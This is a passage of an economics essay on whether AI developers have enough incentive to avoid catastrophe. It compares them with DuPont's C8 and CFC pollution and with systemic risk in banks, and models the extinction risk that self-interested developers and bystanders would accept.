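The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and usually speeding up once people are fairly sure there won't be one. Private companies adopt it too fast if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that would be disastrous for society can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might ruin a democracy while making money for social media platforms. Companies can go too fast or in the wrong order even if they understand the odds of a disaster and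 how uncertain those odds are.

The model also implies that greater benefits don't always justify greater speed. If a disaster would do enough damage, then past some point, the faster a technology improves, the more slowly it should be adopted. This is because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Barnett could fairly object that the model's typical household lives forever, while a real person with a fatal disease can't wait ten years for a cure.

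He could also object to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman justify it on the grounds that many misuses become apparent without widespread adoption. If Barnett is right that people learn mainly through use, early adopters give everyone else useful information, which is a reason to adopt sooner. But it is a better reason to start in low-risk sectors than to adopt AI everywhere at once. A travel agency's mistakes can teach developers something while doing little harm, though perhaps not much about how the same model would behave when running a power grid.

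A developer may choose to remain ignorant of whether its system is harmful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system would do $100 billion more harm than good, and a year of study would reveal whether it would. Waiting a year would cost the developer $2 billion in profit and other people $3 billion in benefits. The study would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so waiting would be better overall. But if the developer bears only 5% of the harm, the study would save it $500 million, less than the profit it would lose by waiting, so it releases the system immediately. If waiting cost other people $9 billion, the total cost of $11 billion would exceed the expected harm prevented, and immediate release would be the right choice.

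Barnett is right that better knowledge would help governments too. To set a charge that varies with the risk, somebody has to estimate the risk, and Askell and colleagues note that regulators who can't do this may be too strict or too lenient. This is a strong argument for investigating early, but it doesn't settle who will pay for the investigation, because knowledge of a danger is a public good, like a published safety method.

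In the invented case, the true chance of disaster without any safety spending is 10%. A developer that bears 5% of the harm and believes the chance is 0.5% will spend nothing on safety. If it learned the true chance, it would spend $161 million. Its own expected costs would fall by about $240 million, and the world's total expected costs would fall by about $7.8 billion. A $1 billion investigation that revealed the true chance would therefore pay for itself nearly eight times over, but the developer would lose money by funding it.

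## Comparison with chemical pollution

Barnes compared AI developers with chemical companies that pollute rivers. DuPont, the American company that made Teflon, did this for decades, and lawsuits later made thousands of its internal documents public. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents to work out what DuPont's executives knew at the time and whether polluting was profitable.

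DuPont used the chemical PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. C8 doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills.

### What DuPont knew

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical stayed in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported a study in which the foetuses of exposed rats had eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with C8 while pregnant, and two had defects of the same kind. The company moved women out of the C8 unit, but it didn't warn the authorities or the people near the plant.

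In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their own homes and other places nearby, and found C8 in the samples. Nine heads of business units met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, install equipment to cut emissions, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favoured stopping. The executives chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of C8.

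Ignorance explains part of this decision. A memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that C8 was not a health hazard at low levels of exposure, though the memo omitted key findings. Shapira and Zingales accept that the executives were unsure how much harm C8 did, and found no clear evidence that the executives consciously decided to hurt anyone. But DuPont also chose not to learn more. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". The threat of lawsuits should make a company more careful, but it may also have discouraged DuPont from doing a study that could have given plaintiffs evidence.

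DuPont was more careful with its own workers than with the community. It had set very low exposure limits for workers before the 1984 meeting, while the memo on the meeting didn't discuss a safe limit for the community. Some workers also lived nearby and drank the local water, so they shared the harm outside the plant. But the people who made the decision worked at headquarters in Delaware.

### Whether polluting paid

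An incinerator for C8 would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales discounted the running costs at 5.6% a year after inflation, so the total cost in 1984, in millions of dollars, was about

1 + 1/0.056 ≈ 19

They put the harm from C8 at $369 million, also in 1984 value. That estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. They calculated that each year of exposure caused 21 extra cases of kidney cancer in this group. The estimate leaves out environmental damage and the effect of illness on survivors' lives. The incinerator was worth building if it prevented even a tenth of this harm.

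DuPont's profits from using C8 were worth about $1.1 billion, three times the estimated harm. These figures show that it should have made Teflon with an incinerator, not that it should have stopped making Teflon. The hypothetical AI developer was in a similar position, because its system could benefit the world and still need more safety spending.

By 2017, fines, settlements and medical monitoring had cost DuPont about $1.1 billion, including $670 million to settle 3,500 lawsuits that year. But at the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, a dollar paid in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984, and Shapira and Zingales valued all the payments at about $100 million. Even if executives had correctly predicted the size and timing of every payment, they would have expected to save the company money by skipping the $19 million incinerator, as long as they thought the chance of having to pay was below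 19%.

An incinerator that prevented all of the harm would have paid for itself only if DuPont had to bear about 5% of it or more ($19 million out of $369 million). If the executives thought there was a 10% chance of having to pay, they expected the company to bear less than 3% of the harm.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the chance must have looked smaller than 19%, because it took four strokes of luck to make DuPont pay. A family of farmers whose cattle had died found a corporate defence lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. DuPont's lawyers had written candid emails without realising that plaintiffs could search them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were ill. Bilott's team then spent settlement money on a study of about 65,000 people, which made it possible to link C8 to specific diseases.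 If each event had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This is the weakest part of their argument, because almost any real sequence of events looks unlikely afterwards, and the truth might have come out in other ways. Without one of the four, DuPont might still have paid something, but less. The 19% also leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, which would make polluting less attractive.

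Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report risks late without facing full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Many companies had evidently thought they could get away with not reporting risks. Polluting was probably profitable for DuPont, though nobody can know what odds its executives had in mind.

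### Settlements since 2017

DuPont spun off the business as Chemours in 2015. The two companies and Corteva, DuPont's former agriculture division, have since agreed to share the costs of old pollution. They settled about 95 more C8 cases for $83 million (Insurance Journal, 2021) and agreed to pay Ohio $110 million over emissions from Washington Works (Fortune, 2023). In June 2026 Chemours reached a settlement with the federal government worth at least $450 million. It includes about $60 million for pollution controls at a West Virginia plant and $280 million for clean drinking water near plants there and in New Jersey (Associated Press, *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M in penalties and relief*, 2026).

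These payments lower the break-even chance only slightly, from 19% to about 16%. Discounted at the same 9.8%, the three settlements together add about $14 million to the $100 million. This overstates their effect, because the federal settlement also covers plants in other states.

The companies have made larger settlements over other sites. Insurance Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle New Jersey PFAS Claims for $875 Million* (2025) puts the present value of the New Jersey settlement at about $500 million, and DuPont (2026) values a settlement with North Carolina at about $355 million. Neither belongs in a calculation about Washington Works, but even a further $1 billion paid in 2026 would have had a present value of only about $20 million to an executive in 1984.

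A chemical company making the same choice today would have more reason to fear a large settlement. In November 2026, 3M agreed to pay up to $7.35 billion to people who say that PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes C8, made them ill. CBS News' *3M agrees to pay over $7 billion to settle PFAS groundwater contamination* also reports that 3M had already agreed to pay more than $10 billion to public water systems. These settlements may deter future polluters, but they came decades too late to affect DuPont's handling of C8.

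### CFCs and the ozone layer

C8 mostly harmed people near the plant, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened everyone, including the people who made them. They are therefore a test of Barnett's idea that people hold back from causing harm they would share. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drifted into the stratosphere, where they released chlorine that destroyed the ozone protecting life from ultraviolet light. Chlorine is a catalyst in this reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

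DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont helped to fund research, promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a significant threat, and lobbied against regulation in the meantime. In 1975, before American regulators acted, Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American regulators then restricted CFCs in aerosols, but European producers kept selling them for that use, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

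When the EPA proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group to resist them. Scientists soon lowered their predictions of ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which customers wouldn't buy while CFCs were cheaper.

British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, two DuPont scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions. In September 1986 DuPont called for worldwide limits on emissions. The company said it had waited because it expected any damage to be gradual, leaving time for research. It added that substitutes could be ready in about five years, but that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough reason to develop them.

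The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000.

DuPont later described its decision as voluntary and based on scientific consensus. The evidence clearly mattered, but DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs had become barely profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few companies had the expertise to make them. Customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. American producers also expected strict rules at home, and DuPont wanted assurances that the treaty wouldn't give European producers an advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed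 political pressure, scientific evidence and commercial incentives.

Sharing the harm seems to have done little by itself to make producers accept limits. European producers depended on the same ozone layer as DuPont and could read the same research, yet they were more reluctant to accept limits. One reason is that a producer's share of the harm can be tiny. Suppose ozone loss would have cost the world $500 billion, or $100 for each of the five billion people then alive. If a million people worked for DuPont or owned its shares, they would together have lost $100 million, or 0.02% of the total.

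This counts against the general claim that shared harm makes companies careful, but it doesn't refute Barnett's claim about extinction. A DuPont executive faced a slightly higher risk of skin cancer over several decades, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill the head of an AI company next year.

### How far AI resembles pollution

| | C8 | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims be identified? | Roughly: 3,500 people with linked diseases sued | Everyone was at risk, but few could prove injury | Easily after a hack, less easily after mass fraud |
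| Delay | Decades | Decades | Often days or months |
| Can victims trace the harm? | Yes, once they knew about C8 | To the industry, but not to one producer | With difficulty if a criminal misused the model |
| Share of harm borne by the producer | Less than a third, even if certain to pay | Tiny | Varies, but extinction would kill everyone at the developer |
| Continuous or single event? | Continuous | Continuous | Either |
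| Can anyone measure it in advance? | Partly, with animal, blood and water tests | Poorly at first | Poorly for the worst harms |
| Could victims collect damages? | Yes, but late | Hardly, with billions of people at risk | For smaller harms |

AI developers have more incentive than chemical companies to prevent harm, mainly because much of the harm from AI appears quickly. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The breach of Hugging Face immediately harmed an obvious victim, and the public knew within weeks whose models were responsible. By contrast, people near Washington Works drank C8 for decades without knowing it existed.

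Even when pollution does harm quickly, compensation can take years. *Chemours, DuPont Settle With 2,658 Residents Before PFAS Trial* (Painting & Coating Industry, 2026) reports that residents near a plant in North Carolina settled on secret terms on the morning of the trial, after about eight years of litigation.

Outsiders can also test an AI model once its developer releases it, whereas few people outside the chemical industry could have tested for a chemical they had never heard of. But outsiders depend on the developer for information about models it uses only internally. American chemical regulation similarly relied on companies to report their own risks. DuPont exploited this by using several names for C8 and replacing its own safety guideline for the community with one 150 times as high. California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents, which would be a similar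 problem if true.

Harm from AI is harder to trace than harm from a chemical like C8. The C8 near Washington Works came from that one plant, and a blood test could detect it years later. A fraudulent email carries no such trace of the model that wrote it, and the criminal who sent it is also responsible. This makes AI-assisted fraud more like CFCs, which mixed in the atmosphere so that nobody could link a particular case of skin cancer to a particular producer.

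It is also harder to know how much an AI developer should have spent on safety. DuPont's executives knew the price of an incinerator and had a fairly clear idea of what it would do, but no developer has a comparable estimate for a measure that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.1%. DuPont's underinvestment is easy to recognise because the incinerator cost so much less than the harm. A developer that spends too little might be making the same choice as DuPont, but it might also not know which safety measures to buy.

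The comparison with pollution fails most clearly for a catastrophe that happens all at once. Pollution accumulates, so a government can charge for each pound of it, tighten the limits as evidence improves and still prevent most of the later damage. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer survived the delay. Governments can regulate AI-generated fraud and fake pornography gradually too. But if a single AI system caused an irreversible disaster, regulators might have had no earlier, smaller harm of the same kind to measure. Since nobody could collect damages after human extinction, the developer would have to pay a charge before anything went wrong, based on an estimate of the risk.

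## Comparison with systemic risk in banking

Barnes also compared AI developers with large banks. For sudden disasters, banking is a better comparison than pollution, because a banking crisis can break out within days. Regulators also try to make banks pay for the danger in advance. Many executives owned large stakes in the banks they ran before the 2008 crisis, so banking also offers evidence on whether people take fewer risks when they have a lot to lose.

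### Why one bank's failure hurts others

A bank's capital is what its owners would have left if it sold all its assets and repaid its debts. In June 2007 Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, had roughly $4 of capital for every $100 of assets. A 4% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out this capital, and its lenders would have borne any further losses.

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's failure can cause another's, which economists call contagion. Fire sales can spread losses even between banks that have never dealt with each other. A bank that needs cash quickly sells assets cheaply, which lowers the price of similar assets and reduces the capital of every other bank that owns them. Weakened banks then lend less, so a bakery with no connection to the first bank may be unable to borrow for a new oven. Governments often use public money to stop the process, which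 passes part of the loss to taxpayers.

Systemic risk is the risk that one institution's failure will spread losses through a whole system. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) treats it as an externality that arises when the financial sector as a whole has too little capital. The paper cites research estimating that banking crises cost 10% to 20% of GDP.

A bank's failure does much less damage when other banks are healthy. When the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995, the Dutch bank ING bought it and took on all its debts, and the financial system carried on. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the other banks were also short of capital, and a worldwide panic followed.

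### Charging banks in advance

Acharya and colleagues turned this difference into a way of measuring how much each bank contributes to systemic risk. In their model, a crisis happens when the total capital of all banks, W, falls below a fraction z of their total assets, A. A bank with assets a and capital w then has a systemic expected shortfall (SES) of

SES = E[z·a − w | W < z·A]

A bank's systemic expected shortfall (SES) is the average amount by which it would fall short of its required capital in a crisis. Suppose a bank has $500 billion in assets and $50 billion in capital, and its required capital is 8% of its assets, or $40 billion. If it would lose an average of $30 billion in a crisis, it would have $20 billion in capital left, which is $20 billion less than it needs. Its SES is therefore $20 billion.

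The best tax on each bank in the model is

(α·g/c)·P(bank fails)·ES + (e/c)·P(crisis)·SES + a constant

The first term covers the government's cost of guaranteeing some of the bank's debts, such as deposits. ES is the average amount by which the bank's debts would exceed its assets if it failed, α is the fraction of its debt that the government guarantees, and g is what each dollar of support costs the government. The second term covers the bank's contribution to a crisis, where e is the harm to the economy from each dollar of missing capital. The letter c is the owners' cost of providing capital, and the constant adjusts the total the government collects.

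If the chance of a crisis next year is 2%, e is $2 and c is 1, the bank in the example owes $800 million for its contribution to systemic risk. It can save $40 million by reducing its expected shortfall by $1 billion. A second bank of the same size might be just as likely to lose $30 billion, but only when other banks are doing well. It would still have its $50 billion in a crisis, which is $10 billion more than it needs, so the formula would reduce its tax by $400 million.

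Crises are too rare for anyone to measure SES directly. Acharya and colleagues instead calculated how much each company's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of days for the stock market. They combined this with leverage, the ratio of a company's assets to the market value of its shares. Their sample was the 102 American financial companies worth more than $5 billion in June 2007. Bear Stearns had the highest leverage and the third-largest losses on bad days, and came first in the combined ranking. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch came next, and all four collapsed or needed rescuing during the crisis. By contrast, the volatility of a company's own shares explained none of the variation in how badly companies did.

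The ranking was less of a prediction than it looks, because Acharya and colleagues used share returns from the crisis itself to decide how much weight to give losses on bad days and leverage. Leverage counted heavily, so Freddie Mac ranked second overall despite ranking only 61st for losses on bad days. A regulator in June 2007 would have had both sets of figures but would not have known how to combine them, although either set alone would have pointed to Bear Stearns.

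Regulators require the largest banks to have extra capital rather than pay this exact tax. Under international rules from the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators, this surcharge depends on a score based on the bank's size, its links with other institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its business abroad. The surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are, and national regulators can ask for more. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge needs another $20 billion of its owners' money. The surcharge makes failure less likely and increases the share of the harm that the owners bear. However, the score mostly reflects how much damage the bank's failure would do, whereas SES reflects how much capital the bank would lack when other banks were short too.

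An AI regulator would struggle to copy either method. A bank regulator can use share prices to study about a dozen very bad days a year, and Acharya and colleagues could draw on research suggesting that extreme losses follow a regular mathematical pattern. Nobody has shown that a similar pattern links small AI incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face, to catastrophes.

### Whether bankers with more to lose were more careful

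Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that these banks did worse.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 98 American banks, with complete data on the chief executive's pay and shareholdings at the end of 2006 for 95 of them. The median chief executive had $35.6 million in shares and options, about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had more than $1 billion and Richard Fuld of Lehman had more than $900 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief executive's exposure as the dollars he would gain if the share price rose by 1%. They compared this with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences such as size and performance in 2006. Returns were 9.6 percentage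 points lower for each increase of one standard deviation in exposure. The result held when they left out the investment banks. Large cash bonuses and options, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no clear connection with returns after allowing for other differences.

The chief executives could have sold their shares if they had seen the crisis coming, but more than three quarters reported no sales. They lost $31.5 million each on average, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign of hedging either, and think the executives probably took risks that they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

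This is good evidence that the executives didn't expect a collapse, but weaker evidence that their incentives were sound. A chief executive who owns many shares has the same kind of exposure as other shareholders, who can profit from risks whose worst losses fall on lenders and taxpayers. The results also depend on how exposure is measured. The percentage of the bank that a chief executive owned had no reliable connection with the bank's share returns.

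In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) replied to an earlier draft of the study, arguing that losses in 2008 reveal little about incentives unless one also counts the money executives had already taken out. They used company filings to follow the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman from 2000 to 2008. The figures below are in millions of dollars at January 2009 prices.

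| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what remained after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Estimated holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while both teams of executives made large net gains. The executives did not have to return any bonuses when the profits that had justified them disappeared. Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that the executives had an incentive to improve short-term results even if this increased the chance of a collapse at some later date.

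They did not claim that the incentive caused the collapse. They agreed that the executives had not foreseen it, and noted that sufficiently optimistic people would have taken the same risks however they were paid. They studied only two banks, both of which failed, so their evidence can't show whether executives who cashed out less ran safer banks. The totals also combine different individual gains. Cayne received about $388 million over the period but had started with shares worth $360 million, so he gained only about $28 million, while Fuld gained $222 million.

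For AI developers, Bebchuk and colleagues' account matters more when a disaster happens after executives have sold their shares, because owning shares restrains people only while they own them. For example, if an executive sells $100 million of shares in 2027, and the developer goes bankrupt in 2030 after its model helps someone shut down a power grid, the executive keeps the $100 million.

Money from earlier share sales would be useless after human extinction, so Fahlenbrach and Stulz's findings are more relevant to that risk. They partly support Barnett, because they suggest that people with a great deal to lose took disastrous risks out of ignorance. But they also suggest that a large personal stake doesn't prevent such ignorance, since bank executives had better access to information about their own banks than almost anyone, and their fortunes depended on using it well.

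### How far AI developers resemble banks

Limited liability protects the owners of both banks and AI developers, since shareholders can lose only what they have invested. But a bank's lenders can charge more interest if they think it is taking too many risks. In the model of Acharya and colleagues, lenders charge enough to cover their expected losses on any debt that the government doesn't guarantee. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic could not charge the developer for the risk it imposed on them, so in this respect limited liability distorts a developer's choices more than a bank's.

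In both banking and AI, many organizations can be exposed to the same failure. Many banks lost money on the same kinds of mortgage investment in 2008, so they couldn't rescue one another. Many businesses now rely on the same few AI models, whose developers use similar training methods. Suppose a hospital has access to three models, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. The chance that all three fail is one in a million if the causes are unrelated, but it could be as high as one in a hundred if the models share a flaw. OpenAI's reply to California's lawsuit suggests that developers share some weaknesses.

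The comparison is less accurate for risk created by the whole sector. A banking crisis in this model requires a shortage of capital across all banks, and strong banks can make up for a weak one. Some AI risks are similar. If one developer went bankrupt, its customers could switch to another, much as ING took over Barings, but they would have no alternative if every developer failed at once. But an AI system that helped to start an epidemic could kill millions of people even if every other developer had been careful. The systemic part of the bank tax would charge nothing for a disaster that one company could cause while the rest of the sector was sound, so a charge on AI developers would need to cover such disasters in full.

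### Whether governments would rescue developers

Banks differ from most companies because their lenders often expect the government to rescue a failing bank. That gives lenders less reason to charge a reckless bank higher interest, so the bank can borrow cheaply to take risks.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, seemed to ask for something similar when she suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government could guarantee loans for the company's data centres. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she said that this would "really drop the cost of the financing" and help attract investment when nobody knew how long the equipment would last. She soon withdrew the suggestion. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her as saying that OpenAI was not seeking a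 backstop and that her use of the word had "muddied the point". Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reports that unnamed American officials had ruled out the idea.

OpenAI's position was less clear than the withdrawal implied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the market should deal with the company's mistakes, but that the company had also asked the White House for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand American industrial capacity. Help for industry in general differs from a guarantee of OpenAI's own debts, but it could still make the company's plans cheaper. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who cited OpenAI's letter to the White House, wrote to the company that she feared it was preparing the ground for government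 guarantees.

Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, rejected the comparison with banks, arguing that no technology company is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. A failed start-up doesn't usually threaten bank deposits, but his argument is weaker if developers borrow enough to endanger their lenders, or if hospitals and power companies can't easily replace the AI models they use.

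The discussion has since moved from guarantees to government ownership. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes talks about giving the federal government 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted other American developers to contribute the same percentage to a public fund. Unlike the stakes the government took in the insurer AIG and the carmakers General Motors and Chrysler during the financial crisis, this one would not be part of a rescue. The Decoder warns that the stake could still lead to a rescue, because a government that owned shares would have a reason to protect them. Kyrylenko, in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (November 2026), objects that such stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

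This financial risk of investing in AI is separate from the risk that AI systems will hurt people. A developer could go bankrupt because customers won't pay enough for its harmless products, and a very profitable developer could cause a catastrophe. A loan guarantee would protect lenders if a developer went bankrupt, but it wouldn't compensate victims of a catastrophe.

The two risks can still affect each other. Cheaper loans would let developers build more data centres and train larger models sooner, whether or not they had made the models safer. Lenders with a government guarantee would also care less whether a developer might have to pay ruinous damages. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4 billion at the same valuation. That loss is small compared with the harm from a major disaster, but it would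 be certain and immediate, while the disaster might never happen.

In disasters short of extinction, governments may also rescue developers without giving them any money. If an AI system helped to start an epidemic, governments would pay for vaccines and hospital care. Unless they could recover the cost from the developer, the public would be paying for the consequences of the developer's choices, and a developer that expected this would have less reason to prevent the epidemic.

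No bailout would be possible after human extinction. An economy can recover from a financial crisis that costs 20% of GDP, and a tax on banks can help pay for the recovery. Money collected from AI developers could reduce the harm from extinction only if it were spent on prevention. Because AI developers cannot expect a bailout after extinction, they lack one of the reasons banks have to be reckless. But this would not make developers more careful if, like the bank executives of 2006, they did not believe that disaster was coming.

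## Whether sharing the catastrophe makes a developer weigh the whole harm

Barnett doubts that fully informed developers have any incentive to be reckless. The simplest test of this leaves out both ignorance and competition. Suppose the head of an AI developer knows exactly how likely her system is to kill everyone, including her, and no rival could build one first.

A developer who would die in an AI catastrophe has a strong reason to be careful, but she may still not weigh the whole harm. If the catastrophe killed eight billion people, a completely selfish developer would count only her own death, and one who also cared about her family and friends might count a few dozen. The selfish developer would fear a 1% chance of human extinction no more than a 1% chance of a fatal heart attack.

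### A risk that the developer would take and a bystander would refuse

Set the loss of a person's life at 1, and let G be what that person would gain, on the same scale, if the AI system succeeded. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, a selfish person accepts the risk as long as (1 − p)·G is at least p, which means that p can be at most

G/(1 + G)

Suppose the head of the developer would gain wealth, fame and power from success, and that these are worth a quarter as much to her as her life. Her G is 0.25, so she accepts a risk of up to 20%. A bystander who would get cheaper services and slightly better medicine might have a G of 0.02, and would accept a risk of only about 2%.

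If the actual risk is 10%, the developer launches the system, even though she estimates the risk correctly and would die along with everyone else if the launch went wrong. On average she gains 0.125, while each bystander loses 0.082. Across eight billion bystanders, the expected loss is equivalent to about 656 million lives.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI developers with a taxi driver who offers to save his passengers five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sensible passengers would refuse, even though the driver would also be risking his own life. Häggström points out that this driver at least asks them. He doesn't think every person on Earth should have a veto over AI, since that would block any project that affects many people, but he argues that developers need democratic consent.

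Häggström also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, about the same as the bystander's limit. That limit has to cover all of AI development. If developers instead took a 2% risk with each new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release.

### When self-interest gives the right answer

The developer and the bystander disagree because one has a G of 0.25 and the other has a G of 0.02. The number of bystanders makes the disagreement more costly, but it doesn't cause it. If everybody had a G of 0.25, a 10% risk would be worth taking for each of them, and adding up the gains and losses of N people would give the same answer:

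N·[(1 − p)·G − p]

The size of N doesn't affect whether this is positive or negative. A selfish developer ignores eight billion deaths, but she also ignores eight billion people's gains, and the two omissions cancel out if she is typical. Barnett's argument requires that the people who decide stand to gain about as much, relative to what they could lose, as everyone else does.

The same condition matters in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two developers. Each fully counts its own loss from ruin, D, but not the other's, so it launches too early given their joint loss of 2D. The doubling matters because the winner takes nearly the whole prize. If both developers gained equally from a launch, their joint gain would double too.

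Even a little concern for other people can greatly reduce the risk a developer would accept. Suppose the head of the developer cares about nine ordinary people as much as herself, and each of them has a G of 0.02. The ten of them have an average G of 0.043, so she would accept a risk of only about 4%, compared with 20% if she were selfish. Her concern would reduce the risk much less if the nine were her co-founders and their families, who would become rich and famous with her.

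### How much risk a self-interested person would accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (He chose the 1% purely for illustration.) People should keep using the AI until

v(c) = g/δ

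Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Population size doesn't affect the result, because everyone shares both the growth and the risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

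How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones also considers a case where extra consumption loses value faster. The standard measure of this, γ, is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, people should stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% rather than 1%, g/δ would be only 5, and people shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

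The answers differ so much because a γ of 2 limits how good consumption can make life. On a scale where the average American's year is worth 6, a year of infinite consumption is worth 7, so G is one sixth. That would justify an extinction risk of about 14% if incomes would otherwise never grow. Jones's second model included ordinary growth of 2% a year, which would take people part of the way to the limit anyway, and the acceptable risk fell to 7%.

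Longer lives change the result far more than infinite wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10% without changing the death rate, people in the second model should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, they should accept up to 29%.

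By Jones's formula with a γ of 2, an average American should accept 10% growth if the yearly extinction risk is below about 1.7%. Someone who consumes ten times as much has a v of 69 and should accept that growth only if the risk is below 0.14%. If consumption were all that mattered, a rich developer would be more cautious than most people would want.

That supports Barnett's view, but the head of an AI developer may want things that money can't easily buy, such as power or a place in history. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, acknowledges that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory". Nobody knows how much such people value glory relative to their lives, so the invented G of 0.25 could be much too high or too low.

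Bostrom's own argument is about life expectancy and considers only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, allowed everyone to keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. In the earlier notation, G is 34, because people stand to gain 1,360 years and lose 40. If the technology added only 20 years, G would be 0.5 and the limit would be 33%.

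When everyone could gain this much, the developer's extra rewards hardly matter. Adding 0.23 to a G of 34 to account for the developer's wealth and glory raises the acceptable risk only from 97.14% to 97.16%. So Barnett's condition is more plausible if AI would greatly lengthen everybody's life than if most of the gains would go to a few people.

The 97% comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the chance of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die of other causes that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

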